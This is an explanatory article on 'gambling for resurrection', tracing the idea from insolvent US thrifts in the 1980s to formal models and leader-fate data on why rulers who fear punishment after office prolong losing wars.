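# Gambling for resurrection: how fear of punishment after losing office shapes leaders' risk-taking, in war and in AI

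## What is gambling for resurrection, and where does the idea come from?

Someone gambles for resurrection when they choose a risky course with a poor expected result because only a great success would save them. Political scientists use the term mainly for national leaders at war. A ruler who expects to lose his office, and perhaps his freedom or his life, after a modest defeat may fight on even when his country has little chance of winning. Victory would save him, and a worse defeat would leave him no worse off. The same reasoning would apply to any large national bet that a ruler controls, including one on artificial intelligence, but the political research mostly concerns war. The idea itself comes from the study of failing banks.

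In football, for example, a team that is a goal down in the last minute of a cup tie will often send its goalkeeper forward for a corner kick. The extra attacker makes an equaliser a little more likely, but the empty goal makes it much more likely that the other side will score again. On average the move makes the score worse, but the team makes it anyway because it will be out of the cup whether it loses by one goal or two.

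The gamble makes sense under two conditions: a small loss is already ruinous, and a larger loss is not much worse. The second condition is called truncated punishment, a limit on how much worse things can get for the person who chooses. Sending the goalkeeper forward is a high-variance strategy, meaning that its possible results lie far apart, whatever their average. If either condition is missing, he should stay in his own goal. For example, if the team won the first leg of a tie by three goals, a one-goal defeat in the second leg does no harm, so the first condition is missing. The second is missing when goal difference might decide which team is relegated, because conceding another goal then does hurt.

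In the football case, the supporters want what the goalkeeper wants, so his gamble is also theirs. But a banker or a ruler can bet with what belongs to other people, and this difference matters a great deal in banking and politics.

### The origin in banking

A savings and loan association, or thrift, is an American lender that takes deposits and traditionally puts most of them into home mortgages. In the 1980s, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a federal agency backed by taxpayers, insured the deposits. Interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981. According to *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991), the surge wiped out the industry's entire net worth, measured at market prices. In 1981, 85% of the roughly 3,750 insured thrifts lost money. Regulators closed or merged some of the worst but let many insolvent ones stay open.

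An invented example shows what the owners of an insolvent thrift stood to gain at the time. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and holds assets worth $95 million. It can lend safely and remain $5 million short, or it can make a bet that wins $35 million one time in five and loses $35 million otherwise, for an average loss of $21 million. A healthy thrift with the same deposits and $140 million in assets can also lend safely or make the bet.

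| | Owners' stake if the thrift lends safely | Owners' stake if the bet wins | Owners' stake if the bet loses | Owners' average stake with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent thrift (assets of $95 million) | 0 | $30 million | 0 | $6 million |
| Healthy thrift (assets of $140 million) | $40 million | $75 million | $5 million | $19 million |

The healthy thrift's owners turn the bet down because it would cost them $21 million on average. The insolvent thrift's owners take it because they have nothing now and the bet gives them a one-in-five chance of having $30 million. The bet raises the insurer's expected loss on the insolvent thrift from $5 million to $32 million.

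Finance theorists had worked out the general form of this logic by the 1970s, according to *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020). The owners of an indebted firm keep whatever is left after it pays its debts, but do not have to make up a shortfall. They in effect hold an option to buy the firm's assets for the amount of the debt, and an option gains value as the range of possible prices widens. In 1977 the economist Robert Merton applied the same mathematics to deposit insurance and showed that the insurance is worth more to a bank that takes more risk.

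*Cleaning Up the Depository Institutions Mess* (Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan, 1989) reports that 468 thrifts with $126 billion in assets were insolvent but still open at the end of 1986, because FSLIC did not have the money to close them. Closing them that year would have cost an estimated $22 billion. By early 1989 the same economists put the cost of the whole clean-up at between $86.5 billion and $136.4 billion, and the government's auditors later put the total at $160.1 billion, according to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*. These sums cover different sets of institutions, and a property slump in the oil states and fraud explain part of the rise. Romer and Weingast still thought that gambling by insolvent thrifts "may well have been largely responsible" for how fast the problem grew.

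The phrase is often credited to two political scientists, Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, but writers on banking used it earlier. In a paper presented at a conference in May 1990, Romer and Weingast put it in quotation marks, as a description already in circulation. The imagery of death and revival is older. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, divided thrifts into the living and the living dead and called the insolvent ones zombies. Two years later, Brumbaugh and colleagues wrote that extraordinary gains "could bring a dead institution back to life". It is not clear who coined the phrase. Downs and Rocke brought the idea into the study of war, with a formal model of why it should appear there.

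The best evidence suggests that troubled banks don't usually gamble for resurrection. Ben-David and colleagues studied American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a crisis. They counted a bank as distressed in any quarter when it ranked in the lowest tenth on both its ratio of equity to assets and a standard measure of its distance from default. Over the following year, the distressed banks on average shrank their assets, closed branches, cut dividends and raised new equity, and measures of their riskiness fell. Even the banks that later failed had been cutting assets and staff, but losses reduced their capital faster than they could shrink.

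The study does not rule out an incentive to gamble. Some banks may have gambled even though the average bank did not, and distressed banks might have cut risk further without deposit insurance. But other forces evidently outweighed the incentive, including supervision, the value of keeping a banking licence, and managers' own interests. Supervision of thrifts was unusually weak in the mid-1980s, which may be why their gambling was so conspicuous. The same probably applies in politics, where a leader can have a real motive to gamble and still be restrained by other forces.

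### Citizens and leaders as principal and agent

The thrifts could go on betting only because public officials let them. *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (Kane, 1989) traces one case through court and legislative records. In 1980, Ohio state examiners discovered that Home State Savings Bank was lending far too much to a single securities firm. The losses were still small, and the examiners recommended immediate action. One superintendent after another chose to wait, and the bank failed in 1985 after losing $145 million on those loans. Kane argues that an official with a short term does better to hide a loss and leave for a good job than to admit it. Romer and Weingast describe similar behavior in Congress, whose members answered to thrifts in their districts while taxpayers took little notice. In 1985 the chief thrift regulator asked for $14–15 billion to deal with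 failing institutions. Nearly two years later, when the shortfall was estimated at $50 billion, Congress provided $10.8 billion.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the taxpayer) hands a task to an agent (the official) who knows more about it and wants something different, and the principal cannot fully check the agent's work. *War is Governance*, a law-review article, describes the same problem in war, where civil society delegates to elected officials, officials delegate to military commanders, and commanders delegate down the ranks, with a conflict of interest at each step.

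Downs and Rocke focus on the relationship between citizens and the head of government. Citizens don't see the intelligence reports that the leader sees, so they cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision when he made it. Instead, they judge by results and remove leaders whose wars go badly. This gives a reckless leader some reason to hold back, though it sometimes removes a good leader after an unlucky war. The same threat of removal also leads a leader to prolong a war he is losing. The citizens will remove him if he makes peace while losing, whereas continuing gives him at least some chance of a better outcome. He therefore keeps fighting a war that the citizens would end if they knew what he knows.

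The prospect of losing office is enough to make a leader gamble, provided that the leader values the job and the citizens have no heavier penalty to impose. The threat of exile, prison or execution gives leaders more to lose, and it gives a reason to gamble to rulers who might otherwise have retired quietly.

The information gap may not be essential either. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which nobody has private information. Leaders need the support of a selectorate, the people who have a say in whether the leader stays in office, and the selectorate cannot commit to keeping a leader who does badly. That alone makes leaders seek risk when the likely outcome is poor and avoid it when the likely outcome is good. In the principal-agent problem, the difference in what leaders and citizens want therefore seems to matter more than the difference in what they know.

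### Starting a war, refusing to end one, and raising the risk

Writers apply the phrase to three decisions that call for different evidence.

A leader whose position is threatened by something other than war, perhaps a failing economy or a restless army, may start a conflict because he hopes that a victory abroad will secure his position. Political scientists call a conflict started to improve a leader's position at home a diversionary war. Not every diversionary war is a gamble for resurrection. For example, a popular president who picks a fight with a very weak opponent to gain a few points in the polls is taking a small risk for a small gain.

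Downs and Rocke had in mind a leader who refuses to end a losing war. The war itself has put him in danger, and he may have entered it for ordinary reasons. Researchers therefore couldn't identify such leaders by studying how wars begin. Counting long wars wouldn't identify them either, because in many long wars neither side is losing.

The third decision is about how to fight. Goemans and Fey give the example of a commander who moves soldiers from one stretch of the front to mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, which makes it easier for the enemy to break through where the line is thin. Their main historical case is Germany's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, which its leaders chose knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. A high-variance strategy can end a war quickly, in victory or defeat. It also need not be a bad bet on average. In Goemans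 and Fey's model, the average outcome is fixed, and leaders choose only how widely the possible results spread. Such a leader may expose his country to a risk it would rather not run, but gambling for resurrection in the strict sense also requires a poor expected result.

### A psychological rival

All of this assumes a leader who calculates correctly and whose stakes differ from his country's. Prospect theory, from psychology, explains similar behaviour in another way. It holds that people avoid risk when they see themselves as ahead and seek it when they see themselves as behind, so a leader who is losing a war will take chances he would have refused at the start, whatever awaits him after office. The two accounts have different implications for how to get a leader to settle. If he is calculating, a believable promise of a safe retirement should make him more willing to do so, but if he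 is reacting to the feeling of loss, the promise may do little as long as he still measures the present against the victory he once expected. Goemans and Fey point out that the psychological account is difficult to test because researchers have struggled to specify in advance the reference point from which a leader counts gains and losses. It could be the border before the war, the furthest advance of his army, or the aims he announced in public. A researcher who is free to choose among these after the fact can describe almost any leader as facing a loss.

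### What has to be true of a real leader

To test the calculating version, researchers need to know what a leader could expect after a fall, and they use a few standard terms. Regular removal is loss of office under a country's own rules or conventions, such as through an election defeat, a term limit or voluntary retirement. Forcible removal, which some studies call irregular removal, is loss of office through force or the threat of it, as in a coup, a revolt or an invasion. Post-tenure fate is what happens to the leader afterwards, which researchers usually classify as safe, exiled, imprisoned or killed. Hein Goemans uses "mixed regime" to mean one between democracy and full dictatorship. Its rulers shut part of the population out of politics and repress their opponents, but only moderately. Goemans thinks these rulers have the most reason to gamble.

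Gambling for resurrection can explain a leader's decision only if he expected that even a modest failure would ruin him and that a larger one would add little to his punishment. His eventual fate is imperfect evidence of what he expected at the time. The second condition may not hold. Goemans and Fey themselves find it natural to suppose that a leader who falls after total defeat could meet a far worse fate than one who falls after a moderate setback. When that is true, the leader has a personal reason to settle early.

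The course he chose must also have looked worse for the country than some alternative open to him. Any leader, even one who could retire comfortably, has a reason to fight on if the enemy would accept no tolerable terms or couldn't be trusted to keep its promises. Goemans and Fey concede that a leader can also make a reckless move to show an opponent how determined he is. Honest misjudgement produces the same long, losing wars. A single case can rarely rule out all these explanations, unless private papers show the leader or his advisers weighing his own survival against the odds. The other kind of evidence comes from comparing leaders in similar military positions. If leaders do gamble for resurrection, those with a safe way out of office should choose differently from those without one.

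## Why would a rational leader choose a bad bet?

A leader who is losing a war can settle or gamble on winning it. Let S stand for what settling is worth to him personally, W for what he gets if the gamble wins, and D for what he gets if it ends in disaster. If the gamble wins with probability p, it is worth pW + (1 − p)D to him on average. He does better to gamble when that average exceeds S, which happens when

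p > (S − D)/(W − D).

The top of the fraction is how much worse off he is if he gambles and fails than if he settles. The bottom is the gap between his best and worst outcomes. When a settlement is almost as bad for him as a disaster, the fraction is close to zero, and a slim chance of winning is enough to make gambling worthwhile for him. The country's losses count only to the extent that they affect him.

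Here are some invented values for a leader who rates staying in office at 100:

| If he settles | If the gamble fails | S | D | Chance of winning he needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe retirement | Retirement in disgrace | 60 | 50 | 20% |
| Safe retirement | Execution | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Prison | Execution | 10 | 0 | 10% |

Fear of punishment encourages a leader to gamble only if it lowers S as well as D. If he can leave office safely after a settlement but not after a disaster, fear makes him less willing to gamble. The leader in the second row fears execution, so he needs three times as good a chance as the leader in the first row before he will bet. The leader in the third row also faces execution, but he will bet on a one-in-ten chance because settling would put him in prison.

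S doesn't have to fall as far as D, though, because a leader who settles is certain to suffer the penalty for settling, while one who gambles suffers the penalty for disaster only if he fails. Let t be the chance of winning he needs to justify gambling. A leader whose chance is exactly t fails with probability 1 − t, so a new danger makes him readier to gamble if it lowers S by more than (1 − t) times as much as it lowers D. In the first row, t is 20%, so a new regime of trials and executions that takes 50 points off D encourages gambling if it takes more than 40 points off S, and discourages it if it takes off less. Foreign governments that threaten a losing ruler with a trial therefore push him towards a settlement only if he believes that settling would spare him.

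### Citizens who can see only the result

In Downs and Rocke's model, even sensible citizens punish a leader for a poor peace as well as for a defeat, because they can judge him only by results. They don't know whether he is adventurous or timid by temperament, and they want to deter him both from starting foolish wars and from staying out of wars worth fighting.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a leader values office at 100 and removal at 0, and that victory in a war would bring him another 40 in prestige. Citizens remove any leader who goes to war and doesn't win. He will then start a war only if he thinks he has at least a 71% chance of eventually winning it, because 71% of 140 is about 100. If citizens kept him in office whatever happened, he would start a war however small his chance of winning. The rule deters war, perhaps too much, since he would stay out of a war with a 60%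 chance of success even though the country might benefit from fighting it.

Now suppose the leader has started a war and it is going badly. If he makes peace today, the country loses 20. If he fights on, there is a 10% chance of a victory that wipes out the loss and a 90% chance of a defeat that raises it to 60, for an average loss of 54. Citizens who knew these odds would make peace. The leader loses his job whether he makes peace or is defeated, so S and D are both 0, and the chance of victory he needs is also 0. A 10% chance of victory is worth 14 to him, so he fights on.

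Citizens could try to prevent this by keeping leaders who make peace in time. But a leader who expects to be kept may start a reckless war, knowing that he can settle if it goes badly. The trade-off isn't always severe. If citizens in the example gave a leader who made peace a 15% chance of keeping his job, he would give up the gamble with a 10% chance of winning, and the minimum chance of success at which he would start a war would fall only from 71% to 68%. But to give up a gamble with a 40% chance of winning, he would need a 56% chance of keeping his job after making peace, and he would then start wars with only a 52% chance of success. A little leniency may therefore be enough to end the most hopeless wars, if citizens can promise it and the leader believes them.

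Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, worked out which rule for keeping or removing leaders citizens would choose if they could commit to it in advance. In their model, a leader with private information about his chances decides whether to demand more from a rival country. The rival can offer a settlement, and war follows if it makes no offer or he refuses it. The best rule always gives a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down a lower chance of keeping office than one who never started it. Whether he should be more likely to keep office after backing down or after fighting depends on how damaging war would be. If the damage would be small, the best rule favours backing down, to offset his taste for fighting. If it would be large, the best rule favours fighting, which strengthens his bargaining position, and the crisis always ends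 peacefully.

Citizens in this model would even gain by rewarding a leader who loses a war. The reward works as insurance, making a leader with a weak position more willing to fight, so the rival offers him more to avoid war. Ashworth and Ramsay didn't trust this result, because nothing the leader does in their model affects how well the war goes, while a real leader who expected a reward for losing might fight carelessly. They therefore assumed that citizens treat winners and losers alike. Their model deals with how leaders get into wars, and leaders in it can't end a war they are losing. But citizens in the model can have good reasons to punish a leader for settling.

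### A leader who cares only about office

In Goemans and Fey's model, both sides have the same information, perhaps because they have already fought long enough to learn each other's strength. The war's outcome, x, ranges from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory). The leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of a selectorate of n people.

Each member of the selectorate backs him with a probability s that rises in a straight line with the outcome. The simplest case is s = x, so that an outcome of 0.4 gives him each member's support with probability 0.4. His chance of keeping office is then roughly

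Φ[√n(s − ½)],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in the brackets. Plotted against the outcome, this makes an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat near total defeat, where he has no hope of a majority. It climbs steeply around the halfway mark and flattens again near total victory, where he is safe anyway.

The leader can accept the expected result or replace it with any gamble that has the same average, including one with a small chance of something much better. With Goemans and Fey's illustrative selectorate of 200, the formula gives these figures:

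| Choice | Average outcome for the country | Leader's chance of keeping office |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for certain | 0.40 | 8% |
| Even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.40 | 46% |
| Even bet on 0.1 or 0.6 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 0.6 for certain | 0.60 | 92% |
| Even bet on 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.60 | 54% |

A leader heading for 0.4 is almost sure to fall. An even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 raises his chance of survival nearly sixfold, because the good result probably saves him and the bad one leaves him little worse off. The next bet gives him exactly the same chance of survival, but its average outcome is worse for the country. Only that bet is gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. A leader heading for 0.6 behaves differently because he is already fairly safe, and the last bet in the table would lower his chance of survival by 38 percentage points.

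This answers an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that leaders who like risk are rare. Goemans and Fey replied that his argument applies to leaders who like risk whatever their situation. The leader they describe does not like risk in itself and seeks it only because of how his supporters respond to results.

The formula understates his desperation because it spreads the number of supporters more widely than an exact count would. If 200 people each backed him independently with probability 0.4, he would keep his majority about 0.3% of the time, not the 8% the formula gives. But independence is doubtful. Courtiers, officers and voters watch one another and respond to the same news, so their support tends to rise and fall together. That would make the real curve less steep, giving a leader at 0.4 a better chance of keeping his majority and less reason to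 gamble.

### Why the worst result enters the best gamble

Goemans and Fey also worked out which gamble a losing leader would pick if he could choose any. On a graph of the survival curve, its two possible outcomes are the ends of a straight line that runs from the point for total defeat to where it just touches the curve. With 200 members and an expected outcome of 0.4, his best gamble is about a 65% chance of an outcome of 0.61 and a 35% chance of losing everything, which gives him a 62% chance of keeping office.

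The leader includes total defeat among the possible outcomes because it is no worse for him than a modest defeat, which would remove him just as surely. Making the defeat worse lets him raise the odds of the good outcome while keeping the average the same.

This is a pure case of truncated punishment, and it can lead him to accept terrible odds for the country. If the payoffs in the threshold rule are his chances of keeping office, S is 0.08, W is 0.92 for an outcome of 0.6, and D is 0, so he needs only about an 8.5% chance of winning to gamble. He would therefore give up a certain 0.4 for a 9% chance of 0.6 and a 91% chance of total defeat, although that cuts the country's average outcome from 0.4 to about 0.05.

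Two things limit the leader's punishment here. Once he is certain to lose office, a worse outcome can't make removal more likely, so the survival curve is flat at the bottom. Every removal also has the same value in the model, whether it follows a disappointing peace or the enemy's arrival in the capital. The first assumption is plausible for most leaders, but the second is much less so. Suppose that a leader who falls after an outcome of 0.2 suffers something worse than ordinary removal. He will turn down the even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 if the extra suffering exceeds about 76% of what office is worth to him over ordinary removal. A leader who expects to be executed after a disaster but only removed after a modest defeat could easily exceed that threshold. One who expects execution either way would not, because a disaster adds nothing to his own punishment. He may still worry that a larger disaster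 would do more harm to his family, his followers or his place in history.

### When the other side can buy him off

The enemy could offer a losing leader a settlement good enough to stop him gambling. Goemans and Fey's main theorem gives the conditions under which this happens. In their model, one leader moves first and either offers a settlement or chooses a gamble. If he makes an offer, the second leader can accept it, or refuse and choose a gamble of his own. If the first leader gambles, the second can add more risk but can't take any away. A leader who wants a low-risk outcome therefore can't force it on an opponent who wants risk, and has to offer terms good enough for the opponent to accept.

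The theorem holds when the selectorates are large enough. If the second leader would probably survive the expected outcome, he doesn't want to gamble and won't accept anything worse than he already has. The result is then whatever the first leader would choose on his own, and if the first leader is losing, he would choose to gamble. If the second leader is instead likely to be removed, the result depends on whose supporters are harder to please.

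For example, suppose the first leader's country can expect 80% of whatever is in dispute and the second leader's country 20%. The first leader needs 50% for an even chance of keeping office. If the second leader's supporters are easier to please, he might need only 42% for the same chance. Together they need 92%, so some divisions would give both leaders a better than even chance. If his supporters are harder to please, he might need 62.5%. Together they would then need 112.5%, so no division could give both leaders an even chance.

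In the easier case, the formula gives the second leader a 37% chance of survival with his best gamble. The first leader can match that by offering him 40% of what is in dispute. This leaves the first leader with a 93% chance of keeping office, compared with 78% if his opponent gambles, so he makes the offer and the war ends. The weaker leader gets twice what he could expect from the fighting because he can threaten to gamble.

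In the harder case, the second leader's best gamble gives him a 25% chance. To match that, the first leader would have to offer him 56% of what is in dispute, which would cut the first leader's own chance to 18%. The first leader has a 74% chance if he lets his opponent gamble, so he makes an offer he knows will be refused, and the fighting goes on. Goemans and Fey interpret this result as explaining why wars start, if the bargaining comes before any fighting, or why they continue with riskier methods, if it comes during the war. Neither leader has miscalculated or hidden anything in either case.

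### What harsher punishment changes

These results don't depend on what happens to a leader after he loses office. If every removal brings the same punishment and he cares only about his own fate, he picks the option with the best chance of keeping office. A heavier punishment makes all his options worse but doesn't change how they rank. A ruler who expects to be executed would therefore choose the same bet from the table as a prime minister who expects a pension.

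The threshold rule gives the same answer. If settling leaves a leader a chance q of keeping office and a failed gamble leaves him none, gambling is worthwhile only if his chance of winning is greater than q, however unpleasant removal may be. A heavier punishment lowers D, the value of a failed gamble, by the full amount of the increase. It lowers S, the value of settling, by only 1 − q times that amount, because he might survive the settlement, so the break-even chance of winning stays at q.

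Punishment affects his choice once he also cares about the country. Compared with a certain 0.4, the even bet on 0.1 or 0.6 raises his chance of keeping office by 38 percentage points but leaves the country 0.05 worse off on average. Suppose he values office at 100 points and would give up 5 points to spare the country a loss of 0.01. The harm to the country then counts as a loss of 25 points to him. If removal means a comfortable retirement worth 60, the bet gains him only 38% of 40, or about 15, so he turns it down. If removal means death, worth 0, the bet gains him 38 and he takes it. The largest average national loss he would accept for that improvement in his chances rises from about 0.03 when he faces retirement to about 0.08 when he faces death.

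His personal gain from a gamble is thus how much it improves his chance of keeping office, multiplied by how much better office is than what follows it. Debs and Goemans built a model of bargaining around these two quantities in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. In their model, a leader is more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome of the dispute has less effect on his tenure and when losing office is less painful. If either quantity is zero, a leader has no personal reason to gamble. This is true of a monarch whose throne is secure whatever happens in the war, even if his enemies would kill him if he lost it.

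A model by Glaeser (2006), in *The Political Economy of Warfare*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. Voters know how good the incumbent is at running a war but not how good the challenger would be, so they are reluctant to change leaders once a war begins. An incumbent who is good at war can therefore protect himself by starting one. He weighs the unpleasantness of leading a country at war against the better chance of staying in office. He is more likely to start a war if office is worth more to him, and less likely if he is popular and expects to survive anyway. Glaeser concluded that "war is most politically appealing for the desperate". This is diversionary war rather than gambling for resurrection, because the war helps the leader before anyone knows who will win it. The model also leaves out any later election in which voters could punish the leader for the damage,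 and Glaeser acknowledged that a leader with a longer view would be more careful.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Goemans and Fey let the leader in their model choose any gamble with the right average, but geography, weapons and generals largely limit real leaders to a few options. Goemans and Fey admit that the ideal gamble may not be available and expect their main conclusions to hold anyway. This seems right when at least one available option offers a real chance of a result good enough to save the leader. But risk alone doesn't help. An army at 0.4 that can gamble only between 0.3 and 0.5 gives its leader about a 25% chance of survival, much less than a bet that could reach 0.6, and an army with no reserves left may be unable to gamble. A leader who does nothing reckless may therefore have had a motive to gamble but no suitable option.

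The model also assumes that war has no cost. Goemans and Fey argue that adding one wouldn't change the result, because the leader who gambles strictly prefers to do so. That holds for a small cost, but not necessarily for a large one. In the bargaining example with the harder-to-please supporters, the gap between 74% and 18% is wide enough that the first leader would still fight at quite a heavy cost to himself rather than make concessions for peace. When the two sides' supporters are about equally demanding, the gap is narrow, and a modest cost could make him prefer a settlement.

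A larger selectorate makes the gamble more attractive because it makes the survival curve steeper. Trading a certain 0.4 for an even bet on 0.2 or 0.6 improves a leader's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points with 50 supporters, 38 with 200 and nearly 50 with 1,000. By this reasoning, leaders who answer to many people would take the biggest risks when losing. Goemans and Fey raise that possibility but leave the comparison between types of regime to later research. The pattern depends heavily on supporters deciding independently. Leaders who answer to many people also often have less to fear after losing office, which this calculation leaves out.

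The hardest assumption to judge is that citizens cannot promise leniency. Goemans and Fey note that citizens would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a weak position, because he would then have no need to gamble. They rule this out because citizens have no reason to keep him once a bad result has arrived. But in a model where everyone knows he began with a weak hand, citizens have no obvious reason to remove him either. Goemans and Fey assume that support falls when results are poor, and the citizens in their model make no decisions. Ashworth and Ramsay instead assume that citizens can commit fully. They point out that a leader who cared only about office would then be easy to manage, because citizens could give him the same chance of keeping it whatever he did, and he would have nothing to gain from a gamble.

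Real promises probably lie somewhere in between. A party can agree to stand by its leader through an unpopular peace, and its members may keep their word because they will want the same protection later. A promise to a dictator is harder to keep. Once he settles and gives up the army and the courts, his safety depends on the rivals who control them, and they may see him as a threat. This commitment problem can keep S low even when everyone involved wants him to settle.

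## What happens to leaders when they lose office or lose a war?

The theory assumes that some leaders stand to lose much more than their jobs. Researchers can check this because they have traced what happened to most national leaders since the late nineteenth century.

The main source is Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) describes a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and just over 3,000 spells in office. The dataset lists whoever actually held power, which usually means the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. For example, it lists Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, although he had formally given up the presidency. About half of the spells lasted less than two years, and one in twenty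 lasted more than sixteen.

For each leader, they record how the leader left office and what happened to the leader afterward. They separate regular removals from forcible ones, which include assassinations, and have another category for leaders removed directly by a foreign state. A coup by local officers with foreign backing, as in Chile in 1973, counts as domestic.

A leader's post-tenure fate is the worst thing that happened to him within a year of leaving office. House arrest counts as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile. The one-year limit is meant to exclude punishment for things he did after he left, but it also excludes any punishment that took longer than a year. Saddam Hussein's fate, for example, counts as imprisonment because he lost power in April 2003 and American soldiers captured him that December, but the Iraqi authorities didn't hang him until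 three years later.

### Fates after regular and forcible removal

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, used an expanded set of data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. His forcible removals include those by foreign armies. These are the fates of the leaders who left office either regularly or by force, where he could establish them:

| How the leader left office | Safe | Exiled | Imprisoned | Killed |
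|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular removal (1,298 leaders) | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Forcible removal (473 leaders) | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

About 8% of leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed by force. Some of the deaths may have been how the leader was removed, since assassinations count as forcible removals. Leaders who left in a regular way still make up about a fifth of all those who suffered one of these penalties, because regular exits are much more common.

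Goemans's explanation for the difference is that someone who has just seized power by force doesn't want the previous ruler to rally his supporters and take it back. Exile, prison and execution all make that harder. The new rulers are usually soldiers. The country's own military carried out 260 of the roughly 500 forcible removals since 1919 that Goemans and colleagues classify by cause, while popular protest brought about only 31.

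Foreign armies have been less deadly to the leaders they depose than domestic opponents have, at least in the first year. Goemans and colleagues know the fates of 72 leaders whom other states directly deposed between 1875 and 2004. More than three-quarters went into exile or to prison, and only one was killed by his captors within a year. Domestic opponents killed a fifth of the leaders they overthrew.

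Resigning may not protect a ruler who fears a coup, because countries with frequent coups may treat former rulers harshly however they leave. Rulers who expect punishment also have a reason to cling to office until somebody throws them out, so many of those who left by regular means may have had little to fear. The 92% figure therefore probably overstates S, the value of settling, for the leaders who are most tempted to gamble.

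Haiti is an extreme case. Goemans and colleagues found that 64% of its former leaders had been punished. Of the eight presidents who fell between December 1908 and July 1915, four went into exile, one went to prison, one died in an explosion and one was executed. A mob dragged the last out of the French legation and tore him to pieces. Goemans and colleagues suggest that people still wanted the job because contenders out of power risked persecution too, and because office offered a chance to get rich. If so, a Haitian president couldn't count on being safe even if he quietly left politics.

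Wim Kok, by contrast, resigned as Dutch prime minister in 2002 over his country's part in failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, then took well-paid seats on the boards of several large companies. Debs and Goemans found that 7% of democratic leaders suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 41% of other leaders. Their bargaining model links a leader's willingness to compromise to his life after office.

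### How defeat in war changes the risk

To measure the effect of war, Goemans estimated two hazards, one for regular removal and one for forcible removal. A hazard is the rate at which leaders still in office lose it at a given moment. He controlled for regime type, economic growth, trade, leaders' ages and how they came to power.

Compared with peace, defeat in war multiplies a leader's hazard of forcible removal by about eight (95% confidence interval roughly four to sixteen), but has no significant effect on the hazard of regular removal. Defeat in an international crisis short of war multiplies the hazard of forcible removal by about 2.4. Goemans writes in one sentence that defeat in war lowers the hazard of forcible removal, but his results table and the rest of his argument make clear that defeat raises it.

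The eightfold increase applies to the year of the defeat. Goemans gave each defeat half its weight in the second year and a third in the third, so the multiplier drops to just under three and then to two. He assumed this pattern of decline rather than estimating it from the data.

When Goemans combined all types of exit, defeat only doubled the hazard of losing office. Most earlier research had used this kind of combined measure, which averages a large effect on removal by coup or revolt with little or no effect on exit by election or retirement. It therefore greatly understates the danger of defeat for a leader who might face a coup.

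Defeat encourages coups, partly because it often leads to a reorganisation of the army, and officers who fought badly may see a coup as a way to save their careers. They may also want to block a peace treaty that would shrink the armed forces. After a defeat, everyone learns at once that the leader has failed, so each potential plotter can be more confident that others will join in or at least stand aside. After Greece lost its war with Turkey in 1922, for example, rebellious officers forced King Constantine I off the throne, and a military court had several of his former ministers shot.

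The effect of victory is less certain. Goemans found weak evidence that it lowers the hazard of regular removal. He estimated a large reduction in the hazard of forcible removal, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Winston Churchill in 1945 and George H. W. Bush in 1992 both lost elections after winning wars, because voters cared more about other things.

Goemans also used his estimates to calculate the chance, shown in this table, that a leader who came to power irregularly is forcibly removed within a year. The last two columns are for leaders who start a war in their first year. Transitional regimes are those changing from one form of government to another.

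| Regime | Stays at peace | Starts a war and wins | Starts a war and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 3% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Presidential democracy | 6% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Autocracy | 9% | 1% | 24% |
| Mixed regime | 15% | 2% | 37% |
| Transitional regime | 16% | 2% | 40% |

The risk after defeat is less than three times the risk at peace, rather than eight times, because in Goemans's results starting a conflict lowers the hazard of forcible removal by about 65%. The model also applies the same multiplier for defeat to every type of regime, so the last column varies because office was already more dangerous in some regimes. It can't show whether defeat matters more to dictators than to democratic leaders. When Goemans ran the analysis separately for each type of regime, defeat in war significantly raised the hazard of forcible removal in all of them.

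### Is the punishment really truncated?

Goemans thinks these results refute Downs and Rocke's version of the theory, which assumes that a leader in trouble will be no worse off after losing a war. In his data, leaders who lose wars are much worse off than leaders who stay at peace. But he also writes that the further punishment a leader can suffer is limited if he already fears forcible removal, so a gamble might be worthwhile for such a leader.

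Both statements can be true if the danger at home is great enough. The mixed-regime leader in the table has a 15% chance of being overthrown if he stays at peace. If he goes to war, that chance falls to 2% if he wins and rises to 37% if he loses, so war reduces his risk only if he has at least a 63% chance of winning. In Goemans's estimates, a draw would protect him about as well as a victory. The break-even chance of winning is between 62% and 67% in every type of regime. A typical leader who has seized power therefore has good reason to avoid a war he will probably lose.

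Now suppose a leader has a 90% chance of being overthrown within the year if he stays at peace, and that war changes his hazard by the same factors. Defeat would raise the risk to almost 100%, while victory would cut it to about 22%. War would then lower his overall risk if he had more than about a 13% chance of winning. The threshold is low because he is already so likely to fall that defeat adds little to his danger. The calculation depends heavily on the benefit of victory, which is the most uncertain of the estimates. It also treats every forcible removal as equally bad for him.

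So truncated punishment seems to apply to leaders in immediate danger, who are a small minority even in mixed regimes. A study that compares all dictators with all democrats, or all secure leaders with all insecure ones, could easily miss them.

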